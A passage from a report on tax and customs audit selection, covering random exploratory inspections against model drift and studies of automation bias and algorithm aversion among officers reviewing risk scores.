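Now suppose customs draws 50 of the 1,000 inspections at random and 25 of those fall on B. After a year, B has had 300 inspections and about 30 hits. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is:

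√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The usual 95% range runs from about 6.6% to 13.4%, which includes 8%, so a year of data would move the estimate for B towards 10% without ruling out the old one. A larger error would show up sooner. If B's true rate were 20%, the first 100 inspections would produce about 20 hits, enough to rule out 8% within four months.

The random inspections don't reduce the number of frauds found here, because both sectors yield the same number of hits. If the model had been right about the 12% and 8%, the 25 inspections in B would have found two frauds a month instead of three, a small loss in exchange for being able to discover a mistake.

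### A customs simulation with data from three countries

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) tested exploration on several years of import records from three African countries, which the paper calls M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly everything. Without such records, the researchers could not have known what a different choice of shipments would have found. All three countries planned to inspect less in future.

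The simulation gave the model one month of declarations with known results. Each week, the model ranked the new declarations, received the results only for the ones it selected, and retrained. The share of shipments inspected began at 100% and fell by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10%, where it stayed for the remaining years.

One policy always chose the shipments with the highest fraud scores for inspection, which researchers call exploitation. A mixed policy chose 90% of its inspections that way and the other 10% at random. The last two columns show the extra duty each policy found, as a share of the maximum possible from inspecting 10% of shipments. These shares are averages over 13 weeks.

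| Country | Declared imports | Fraud rate | Highest scores only | With 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In M and N, the gains from random inspections roughly offset the losses. In T, the performance of the model without them fell sharply, to little better than choosing every shipment at random, which found 11.1%.

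The likely cause is *concept drift*, a change over time in the patterns a model has learned. For one group of goods in T, two countries supplied most imports until 2017, when a third took over. The exploitation-only model kept selecting the same importers. Its 410,949 selected items came from only 1,392 importers, whereas the exploratory tenth of the mixed policy's selections alone covered 8,744 importers.

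Of the exploratory inspections that the exploitation-only model would not have made, only 5.8% found fraud. The gain came from better rankings in the other 90% of inspections, so the hit rate of the exploratory inspections understates their value. Among items that only the mixed policy's ranking selected, 36.4% were fraudulent and the average extra revenue was $1,882, compared with 5.9% and $138 among items that only the exploitation-only model selected.

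For example, between January 2015 and August 2017, one importer in T made 59 declarations, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulation inspected none. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud on a $478 shipment. After retraining, the model flagged the importer's later frauds, including one on goods worth $83,377, while the exploitation-only model never caught this importer.

#### More elaborate ways to explore

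Random drawing is the simplest kind of exploration. Kim and colleagues also designed a method, gATE, that looks for the most informative shipments:

1. It measures how much each shipment's result would change the model.
2. It gives more weight to shipments with a fraud score near 50%, where the model is least certain, and to those with more duty at stake.
3. It picks a varied set, so that officers do not inspect fifty near-identical shipments.
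4. If the model has recently performed badly, it switches to random selection, partly to protect against importers who have worked out what the model looks for.

Methods of this kind found far more than random drawing when exploration made up all the inspections, but added almost nothing when it made up only a tenth. In T, the three methods the researchers tried reached 57.5% to 57.7%, compared with 56.7% for random drawing. Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with a simple method. Random drawing also has known probabilities, so customs services can use the same inspections to estimate the overall fraud rate.

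The best share of exploratory inspections varied widely. After 120 weeks, it was 1% for M and 30% for T. On a single year of artificial data, exploration slightly reduced the revenue found, perhaps because a year is too short for the benefits to appear.

The simulation probably overstates how well both policies would perform. Its officers inspect every shipment the model selects, whereas inspectors in Senegal did not carry out every audit on their lists, and its importers cannot change their behavior in response to inspections. The difference between the policies in T is large enough to remain credible despite these limitations, but it comes from one country.

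### Finding tax and measuring the tax gap together

Tax authorities also explore to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS has traditionally used about 15,000 random research audits a year to measure non-compliance, and separate audits to pursue the returns that looked most likely to be wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by academics and IRS staff, examined whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

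The study used research audits from 2006 to 2014 to represent the whole population. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using about 500 entries from each return. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice. The first two years' selections were random, to give the model initial training data. The researchers repeated the simulation with 20 different subsets of the data.

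Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, replaces a strict ranking with a weighted lottery:

1. A random forest predicts the tax adjustment for each return.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It draws a bin at random, favouring those with higher predicted adjustments, and then draws a return at random from within the bin.
4. After the audits, it weights each result by the inverse of the return's chance of selection to estimate the average adjustment for everyone.

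One setting controls how strongly the lottery favours risky bins. Another sets a minimum probability for every bin, so that none gets close to zero. In the table below, bias is the average error of the population estimate, and spread is how much the estimate varied across the 20 subsets. A no-change audit is one with an adjustment below $200.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
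|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Bin sampling, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in tax found among the first four methods are within the margin of error. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions did at least as well as any other method, unlike in country T. Henderson and colleagues suggest that this method explored by accident, because the model made errors and the mix of returns changed every year. They warn that accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

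Bin sampling removes nearly all the bias, but its estimates vary widely. The typical error, which combines bias and spread in the usual way, is about 25% for the more precise version of bin sampling. It is about 10% for the biased method, which has 10% random audits and uses a model to fill in the unaudited returns. The argument for bin sampling is that averaging several years of estimates reduces spread but not bias, and that the size of the bias can't be determined from the audits alone. US government guidance has also required statistically valid estimates of improper payments. An unbiased method therefore makes sense for a figure that the government publishes, while a steadier one may be more useful for planning next year's audits.

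The study also tested an "optimistic" rule, which raises the score of any return whose prediction is uncertain. In principle, this would make sector B more likely to be inspected, because there is little data on it. In the IRS data, the rule selected more people with high incomes without finding more tax. Predictions for high incomes vary a lot, and more audits may not reduce that variation. The rule raises the scores of returns that are hard to predict even with more data, as well as those that are uncertain because data is lacking.

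### What a lottery can learn

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study the same problem mathematically for insurers choosing which claims to investigate. They call a selection strategy *consistent* if a model trained on the selected claims eventually learns the true relationship between a claim's traits and fraud.

The researchers prove that a strategy is consistent if the true relationship can, in principle, be recovered from an endless series of the strategy's results. They conjecture that a strategy meets this condition if the investigated cases keep varying in every trait. They support this conjecture with simulations but do not prove it.

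In one simulation, insurance claims have two traits, each scored from 0 to 1, that contribute equally to fraud. An insurer who always investigates the most suspicious claim sees only claims with the maximum score on both traits. After 1,000 investigations, the insurer knows how risky the two traits are together but not how much each contributes. Similarly, a tax office that audited only cash businesses that file late would not know how risky a cash business that files on time is. In the simulation, choosing claims by a lottery weighted by their predicted chance of fraud gives the insurer enough variety to learn that the two traits contribute equally.

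A purely proportional lottery would use most of a tax authority's audits on low-risk returns, because there are so many of them. If 100 returns have a 60% chance of error and 9,900 have a 5% chance, only about 11% of the draws go to the risky ones. A steeper lottery, such as bin sampling, avoids most of this problem.

Revelas and colleagues also prove that an authority that fits the right kind of model can update it in the ordinary way, without weighting, as long as selection depended only on past results and recorded traits. Officers break that condition if, for example, they choose restaurants because of the queue outside and the queue is not in the data. The standard update will then give the wrong answer. This is another reason to record why an officer added a case.

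### Learning more from few labels

Many customs services inspect 5% of declarations or fewer, so a model may have no inspection result for 95% of them. In *GraphFC*, Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023) try to learn from the uninspected declarations too, using a network that links declarations with the same importer or tariff code. Their model first learns the network's structure from all declarations, then uses the inspected ones to predict fraud and lost duty. When it assesses a declaration from a new importer, it can therefore use information from others with the same tariff code.

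The researchers tested the method on records from three countries, hiding 95% of the results used for training. In one country, inspecting the top 5% of declarations caught 40.5% of frauds, against 11.5% for DATE, the model that Kim and colleagues used. In the second, the method caught 28.2%, against 24.9% for DATE. In the third, the main version did slightly worse than DATE (11.8% against 12.9%), though a variant did better.

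Singh and colleagues chose the 5% of results at random, so their test shows that the method works when labels are scarce, but not whether it works when they are biased. If officers never inspect sector B, the network contains no results from B to pass along. The method therefore cannot replace exploration, though it makes each exploratory inspection more useful because the result also informs predictions for related shipments.

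### Random audits and their critics

The IRS's DIF formula largely avoids the feedback loop because, according to Henderson and colleagues, the IRS fits it only to random research audits, not to the audits that DIF helped to select. The research audits check almost every line of a return, so they can also find problems that nobody suspected.

Pakistan's tax authority chose audits completely at random in some years. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses those years to estimate how much revenue an audit of each kind of taxpayer brings in, both immediately and through later behaviour. This work is the source of the large gain from better targeting that the EU Tax Observatory reports for Pakistan. Italy had no such years, so researchers had to rely on returns that officers audited late. Pakistan's customs trial creates similar data by sending a random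 sample of declarations through full inspection.

In the study by Henderson and colleagues, random audits found less than a third as much tax as audits of the returns with the highest predictions. At that rate, making a tenth of all audits random would reduce the tax found by about 7%, and the simulated loss was 5%.

Random audits also burden compliant taxpayers. Just over half of the random audits in that study ended in no change, compared with 36.5% of the targeted ones. Critics object to this burden and say random audits neglect areas where the authority already knows of evasion. An audit that finds nothing may also make the taxpayer less willing to comply in future.

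These objections have good replies, though none removes the burden. An authority can learn where evasion is common only by auditing, and that knowledge goes out of date without new random audits. Targeted audits also burden honest people, and when the model is wrong, they burden the same kinds of people year after year, whereas random selection spreads the burden evenly. The authority could also compensate people whose random audit finds nothing, or limit some research audits to checks against records it already holds, though such checks would miss unrecorded cash.

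#### Smaller samples

The IRS has tried to make its research sample smaller and more efficient by using AI to choose the returns. For 2019, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, it selected 4,000 returns with AI and 4,000 by the traditional method. The 2020 sample had about 1,500 returns, all selected with AI, and the 2021 sample had 4,000.

The IRS plans to evaluate the new process partly by the number of no-change audits and the size of the tax adjustments, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). These are fair measures of the burden on taxpayers, but a research sample should also show how much people comply. A process that left out most honest taxpayers would have a low no-change rate, but it would be useless for measuring compliance unless every return kept a known chance of selection. The plan also compares the predicted and actual numbers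 of no-change audits, which is a better test of whether the models work.

Such a sample can be small. In the UK, small businesses account for the largest share of the tax gap, which HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) puts at £59.2 billion in total. Yet TaxWatch's *The best spent money in Whitehall?* reports that the small-business estimate rests on 337 returns, from a population of more than five million taxpayers. If half of those returns contained errors, the national error rate would have a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. Dividing the sample among ten sectors would widen the margin to about 17 points for each sector, which is too wide to guide targeting.

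Random selection removes the bias in who gets audited, but audit results are still biased because examiners miss some non-compliance. GAO reports that the IRS raises its estimate of under-reported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year to allow for undetected non-compliance. Nearly half of the estimate is therefore tax that the audits did not uncover.

### Drift and when to retrain

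Retraining more often does not correct drift if the new data come only from the model's own selections. In country T, the exploitation-only model was retrained weekly on a growing set of results, but its performance still collapsed. It needed results from unfamiliar importers, which only exploration supplied.

How often retraining is worthwhile depends on how fast results arrive. Customs officers often know within days whether a declaration was wrong, so weekly updates are realistic, and Kim and colleagues suggest daily ones for countries with more trade. Tax results take much longer. The IRS did not publish its tax gap estimate for tax years 2014 to 2016 until October 2022. A tax model retrained every week would mostly be trained on the same cases again.

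IRS officials told GAO that they intend to update the models that choose research audits when new data show a need, rather than on fixed dates. An IRS memo also calls for a performance check every year. This approach is sensible because an annual check takes little work, while retraining without a reason can add errors. But it depends on the IRS knowing how to judge an updated model, and in May 2025 officials said that work on a validation process was on hold because of competing priorities.

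The random sample gives the best warning of drift. Each month or year, the authority can compare the number of errors the model predicted in that sample with the number officers found. Suppose the model predicts 30 errors in 300 random inspections. If its predictions are still accurate, officers will usually find between 20 and 40, so a count of 50 is a strong reason to retrain. The hit rate among flagged cases is a poorer guide, since it can stay high while a new type of fraud grows in a sector that nobody inspects, or fall because officers have become busier.

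When tax law changes, the authority can draw extra random cases from the returns that use the new rule, and rely on officers' judgement until the results are in.

### Officers as a source of variety and as a filter

Officers can explore without intending to. When an officer overrides the model upward in sector B, the inspection produces a result that the model would otherwise lack. In US customs in the 1980s, inspectors chose almost a third of inspections themselves. Cases chosen by officers are especially useful for spotting new schemes.

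Cases that officers pick on suspicion are much less useful for estimating rates. If officers pick 50 suspicious shipments from B and find fraud in 15, B's fraud rate is not necessarily 30%. Nobody knows what chance each shipment had of being picked, so weighting cannot correct the figure. The authority should use these cases to look for new patterns but leave them out of its estimates of fraud rates.

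Differences between officers can also help if the authority assigns flags to them at random. Suppose one officer opens audits on 90 of every 100 flags and finds 45 errors, while an equally skilled colleague opens 60 and finds 42. Their flags are alike on average, so the extra 30 audits seem to have found only about 3 errors. This suggests the second officer was right to drop most of those cases. Real comparisons need several hundred flags per officer, because chance can easily produce a gap of 3 errors in 100.

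#### When officers decline exploratory cases

Officers can undo exploration by dropping the cases it selects. An exploratory case often looks dull, since the authority chose it because it was random or uncertain. Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, in *SEL-BALD*, study this problem. They describe an officer's discretion as a function *e(x)*, the probability that the officer will agree to examine a case with traits *x*. The expected value of sending the officer a case is then:

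expected information = *e(x)* × information gained if the officer examines it

If a case would give the model 10 units of information but officers accept only 10% of such cases, sending it yields 1 unit on average. A case worth 4 units with an 80% acceptance rate yields 3.2. An algorithm that ignored the acceptance rate, *e(x)*, would keep sending cases of the first kind, and officers would spend their time refusing them. Because *e(x)* is unknown at the start, the algorithm by Gao and colleagues estimates it from past refusals and sends some cases partly to learn what officers will accept.

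This makes good use of officers' time, but it can preserve their blind spots. If officers always refuse cases from a remote district, the algorithm learns to stop sending them, and the district drops out of the data. An authority should look at where *e(x)* is close to zero and find out why. The reason may be a legal bar, a lack of travel money or a mistaken belief that the district is honest.

Officers' refusals also make the weights wrong. If the authority draws a return with a probability of 5% and officers open 60% of such returns, the real chance of an audit is 3%, and each result should count about 33 times instead of 20. Even the corrected weight works only if refusals are unrelated to whether the return is wrong. Forbidding overrides of random cases, as US customs did in 1989, is much simpler. If an officer cannot complete a random case, the authority should record its result as unknown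 and not substitute an easier case.

### Setting an exploration budget

An authority can start from what it needs to know. The number of random inspections needed to estimate a rate *p* with a given standard error is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of that error. For a fraud rate near 10%:

| Standard error | Random inspections needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 100 |
| 2 percentage points | 225 |
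| 1 percentage point | 900 |

Halving the error takes four times as many inspections, and each group needs its own sample. Measuring 20 sectors to within 2 points takes 4,500 inspections. If the authority can carry out only 1,000, it could merge sectors, accept a wider margin of error or spread the work over several years.

The agency can also direct random draws to the groups it knows least about. In the two-sector example, half of the 50 random inspections went to A, which was already getting 950 others. Drawing all 50 from B would give it 600 a year and reduce the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.2 without adding inspections. A few random draws should still go to A, because targeted inspections provide little information about A's low-scoring shipments.

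The number of hits lost to exploratory inspections is the number of those inspections multiplied by the difference between their hit rate and that of targeted ones. If targeted inspections have a hit rate of 30% and random ones 10%, then making 50 inspections a month random loses about 10 hits, out of roughly 300. A manager can weigh that loss against the risk of a collapse like the one in country T.

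The right share of inspections to set aside for exploration varies between authorities. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, 2021) reports that four countries each needed a different amount, and proposes ADAPT, a method that adjusts the amount according to the model's recent performance and the degree of drift. An algorithm in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) similarly shifts inspections towards whichever strategy has been working best, within minimum and maximum limits. The minimum matters because exploration usually seems to bring little benefit until the patterns change. An authority without these tools could reasonably start by using 5% to 10% of inspections for exploration, and increase the share if the results of random inspections keep differing from the model's predictions.

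When budgets shrink, offices should keep the same number of random audits, even though these are an obvious thing to cut because each brings in less money than a targeted one. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of random audits, not on their share of the total. An office that goes from 1,000 inspections a month to 700 still needs 50 random ones to learn as much as before, so their share should rise from 5% to about 7%.

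## Preventing over-reliance on the score

Random audits reveal a model's mistakes only after the audits are completed. Until then, the main protection against a wrong score is the officer who reviews it. That review fails if the officer accepts every score, and it fails less visibly if the officer ignores good ones. Researchers have found both tendencies, but mostly outside tax and customs, so each study's value here depends on how closely its task resembles an officer's work.

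### How over-reliance develops

An officer can accept a flag in seconds but has to read the file to check it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip independent checks. An officer with 40 flags to clear by Friday is in a similar position.

A reliable system can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Audit flags are rarely that accurate, since many of the audits they lead to end in no change. But screening officers seldom see those failures, because the results arrive a year or more later and often go to someone else. The flags can therefore seem more accurate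 to officers than they are.

Seeing the score first can also bias a review. An officer who sees a score of 95 before opening a return expects to find something wrong, and may read ambiguous entries as evidence of it. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the effect is stronger when people have little time to decide.

Unequal blame gives officers another reason to agree. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability *p* that a flagged return is fraudulent. Dropping the flag risks blame *M* for a missed fraud, and pursuing it risks blame *N* for an audit that finds nothing. An officer who wants only to avoid blame will pursue the flag whenever:

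*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*

If a missed fraud brings 30 times as much blame as a fruitless audit, an officer who wants to avoid blame should audit whenever the probability of fraud, *p*, is above 1 in 31, or about 3%. The flag probably creates much of this imbalance. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would protect an officer who left an ordinary return alone. Once the return is flagged, leaving it alone becomes a recorded decision to ignore a warning.

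Officers can also lose the skill needed to disagree with the score over time. In Lenjou (2025), *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police*, a Belgian customs officer who now inspects what the computer selects says, "We have lost our touch." Officers hired after the system arrived may never have chosen a shipment to inspect themselves.

### Finding the errors in case data

Automation bias can lead an officer to follow a wrong flag or miss a problem the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion can lead an officer to reject a correct flag. Each of these errors leaves different evidence.

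| Officer's error | Example | Sign in the case data |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a wrong flag | Audits the plumber although the file explains her mileage | Selections jump at the score cutoff, but the extra audits find little |
| Misses an unflagged problem | Checks her mileage log and overlooks her cash jobs | A full re-examination finds errors mainly outside the flagged items |
| Rejects a right flag | Drops an accurate flag on a dentist | Audits of a random sample of dropped flags find more than the officer's own choices |

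The first sign relies on returns near the cutoff being almost alike. In an invented example, officers read 100 returns that scored just below the cutoff and 100 that scored just above it. They select 30 from the lower group for audit and find errors in 18, then select 60 from the upper group and find errors in 24. The high-risk label led to 30 more audits, which found only 6 more returns with errors, a hit rate of 20% for the extra audits. A real test would need several hundred returns on each side to rule out chance, and officers would have to read some returns from below the cutoff, which they normally don't.

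Re-examining closed audits can show which problems examiners missed. Suppose a first examiner found 40 errors in flagged items and 5 in unflagged items across 50 audits. A second examiner fully re-examines the same audits and finds 2 more errors in flagged items and 20 more in unflagged items. The first examiner missed 2 of the 42 errors in flagged items but 20 of the 25 in unflagged items. Errors in unflagged items may be harder to see, so the fairest comparison is with examiners who worked similar cases without seeing the flags.

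### Three Dutch experiments

The best-known test among public officials found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to act as school board members who could keep only two of three new teachers. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score and the rest that human consultants had. They told both groups the score was 95% accurate.

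The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two pieces of evidence always conflicted. Participants counted as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the human experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
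| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments were small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts.

The second and third experiments also tested whether people are more likely to follow advice when it fits an ethnic stereotype. The researchers gave the low-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, and analysed the answers of participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% the one with the Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant only in a test for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, or 0.083 in the usual two-sided test). It was larger when the score came from human experts (12.9% against 6.2%) than when it came from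 the algorithm (11.6% against 10.6%), though that contrast could be chance. There is some evidence, then, that people follow advice selectively, but none that an algorithm makes them more selective.

The civil servants in the third experiment did the reverse, dismissing the low-scoring teacher less often when she had a Moroccan name (5.0%) than a Dutch one (8.3%). They worked for ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies, and answered just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them wary of both algorithms and discrimination. The 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms showed no clear difference between following the algorithm (6.9%) and following the experts (8.8%). Some participants may also have wanted to look fair because a government-linked panel had invited them.

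These experiments show that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but they are weaker evidence on whether officers check enough. Participants saw the contradicting evidence on the same screen as the score, whereas an officer has to look for it in the file. Each participant also made only one such decision, with no queue waiting. Most overrode the score, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, although anyone who believed the 95% accuracy figure would have had good reason to follow it. They seem to have trusted a description in words more than a number. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience of systems that work well.

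Dutch police officers also relied on their own views. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock predictive policing system and found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. An earlier version with 124 officers (Selten, 2021) likewise found confirmation bias but not automation bias. Officers who follow only advice that confirms their hunches are unlikely to be misled by the model, but they will also learn little from it.

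### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether trained staff notice wrong scores in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies hotline staff who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault gave the model some incorrect data, often zeros, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

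The analysis covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff responded to the tool by investigating a larger share of the calls that warranted the mandatory label, up from 58% to 71%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Staff also compensated for many scores that were too low. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated calls with a higher true score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

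Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those given the label by mistake, though some of the mislabelled calls may have deserved an investigation anyway. Below the highest range of scores, staff treated overestimated calls much like correctly scored ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say the staff probably succeeded because they could hear what the caller said, could look up the original records, which the fault had not affected, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not test these reasons separately. It also measured mistakes against the score the model would have given without the fault, which is itself a prediction.

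Child-welfare hotline staff considered every call, including those with low scores, but a screening officer at the IRS normally reads only high-scoring returns. This difference matters because a return with a mistakenly low score never reaches anyone who could correct it. Tax officers are therefore best placed to catch scores that are too high, which is the error the hotline staff handled less well.

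A randomised trial in another US county suggests that a score can help staff who do not simply follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let child-welfare teams consult a similar score for a random set of reported families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score. The teams investigated the same share of families overall with or without the score, and no more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to facts it did not include, such as recent changes in a family. Teams of about five discussed each case, which few tax offices could do for routine flags.

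### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

People check less when disagreeing takes more work. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click "incorrect", and this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

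The type of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Similarly, an officer may recognize that a flag is wrong when it is based on a mistyped figure, but not when it is based on a misreading of tax law.

In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). That understates how often experts gave in to bad advice, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent but seems to have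 made the resulting errors larger.

Kahn and colleagues measured both over-reliance on algorithms and aversion to them among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 demographically similar members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than the public did. Their training may explain this, but so might differences in who becomes a cadet or who volunteers for a survey.

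Over-reliance seems weaker among professionals doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had little stake in the task. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Other studies of this kind did find it, but the effect was much weaker. This is encouraging for tax authorities, although experts in a study know they are being observed and may be more careful than usual.

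Language-model assistants could increase over-reliance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, but a fluent explanation can be wrong. A tax officer who receives a well-written paragraph on why a plumber's expenses are suspicious may feel that someone has already read the file. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to give useful support to people who judge answers with an AI's help when they know the AI is usually right. There is little evidence yet on revenue officers who use such assistants.

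### Evidence from tax and customs

The way Belgian customs organises work can discourage officers from looking beyond the flag. Lenjou spent three months in the customs administration, met more than 70 officers, and interviewed 39 people from customs, police, industry and other fields. Officers used to choose, plan and carry out their own inspections. Now a central department writes the risk profiles, regional teams refine the selections, a control room schedules them, and front-line officers open the goods.

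Front-line officers complained that they did not know why the system had selected certain goods. The control room's time limit for each inspection includes driving to the site and finding the shipment. A regional director said officers may not inspect goods they find suspicious unless someone has scheduled the inspection. These conditions make it easier to miss unflagged problems, but Lenjou did not measure how many of them officers missed. Some officers saw a benefit in the division of work, because a criminal gang would have to bribe several departments to protect a shipment. The regional teams keep some local knowledge in the selection process.

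In Australia, the concern is that officers hold on to old judgements about taxpayers. The Tax Ombudsman's *Bias isn’t always seen* (July 2026) reviewed four Australian Taxation Office (ATO) programmes that deal with serious non-compliance. One submission said, "Once you are marked in the system, there is no going back." In three of the programmes, the ATO is supposed to reassess a taxpayer's risk as their behaviour changes. The fourth, criminal investigation, looks at past conduct.

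The Ombudsman found no systemic failure, but it also found that no internal check in the past five years had assessed how well the ATO's controls manage bias. Quality reviewers in criminal investigations must assess whether officers investigated "fairly and without bias", but have no guidance on how to do so. The Ombudsman's review relied on submissions, documents and ATO data, and did not measure how often bias occurs or test whether the controls work. The ATO accepted both recommendations, to test its controls and to close the gaps in them, but stressed that using a taxpayer's history as evidence of risk is not in itself bias.

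Officers can easily count the same history twice, once through the score and again in their own judgment. Suppose returns of a certain kind have a 10% chance of a serious error, and a past penalty triples the odds. The odds rise from 1 in 9 to 3 in 9, which is a 25% chance. If the model already uses the penalty as an input, its score includes this increase. An officer who sees the penalty beside the score and triples the odds again arrives at 50%. Telling officers which facts the score already includes would help prevent this.

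Image screening provides a more direct test, though in airports. Software at security checkpoints marks areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues studied how 112 trained screeners responded when the software was wrong. CASRA (2025), a Swiss security research centre involved in the study, reports that screeners detected fewer knives when the software raised a false alarm elsewhere in the image. The false alarm had drawn their attention away from the knife.

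Customs officers may face the same problem with cargo. The European project ACXIS designed software to draw a red frame around suspicious areas of cargo images and leave the decision to the officer (CASRA, 2017). The airport result suggests that officers should search the whole image even after they have checked the framed area. In a tax audit, the equivalent is to look beyond the three issues on the classifier's list.

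### When officers reject good advice

Algorithm aversion can do as much harm as over-reliance. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human judgement despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. People also relied on a system less after seeing it repeat the same mistake. This is a particular risk with audit flags, because even a good model produces many false alarms. An officer who remembers three fruitless audits in a row may give up on a model with a hit rate of 60%, even though any three audits it flags have a 6% chance of all being fruitless.

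*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that in one study of real decisions, US judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites an experiment in which people who saw a tool's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the tool alone, so they would have done better to follow it more often. However, another study found that some judges outperform the algorithm, so a high override rate does not prove that judges are averse to using algorithms.

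A new tool's effect can also fade. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pre-trial decisions in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score when the defendant was black, a sign of selective adherence. A tax authority that evaluates a new score after six months might therefore see an effect that does not last.

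Inspectors in Senegal often did not pursue the cases the algorithm selected. The audits they chose themselves detected more evasion, so their reluctance may have reflected sound judgment rather than an aversion to algorithms.

Researchers disagree about which tasks lead to automation bias and which lead to aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly involved diagnosis, where the answer already exists, while studies of aversion have mostly involved forecasts. In the 2025 survey, however, most of the studies that found automation bias involved forecasts. Audit selection has features of both tasks, because the return is already right or wrong but the officer cannot yet see which. An authority therefore has to measure which error its own officers make.

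To prevent over-reliance on the score, an agency needs to know both the share of wrong flags that officers drop and the share of right flags that they keep. Suppose two officers each review the same 100 flags, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Trusting officer | Sceptical officer |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags kept | 57 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Wrong flags dropped | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
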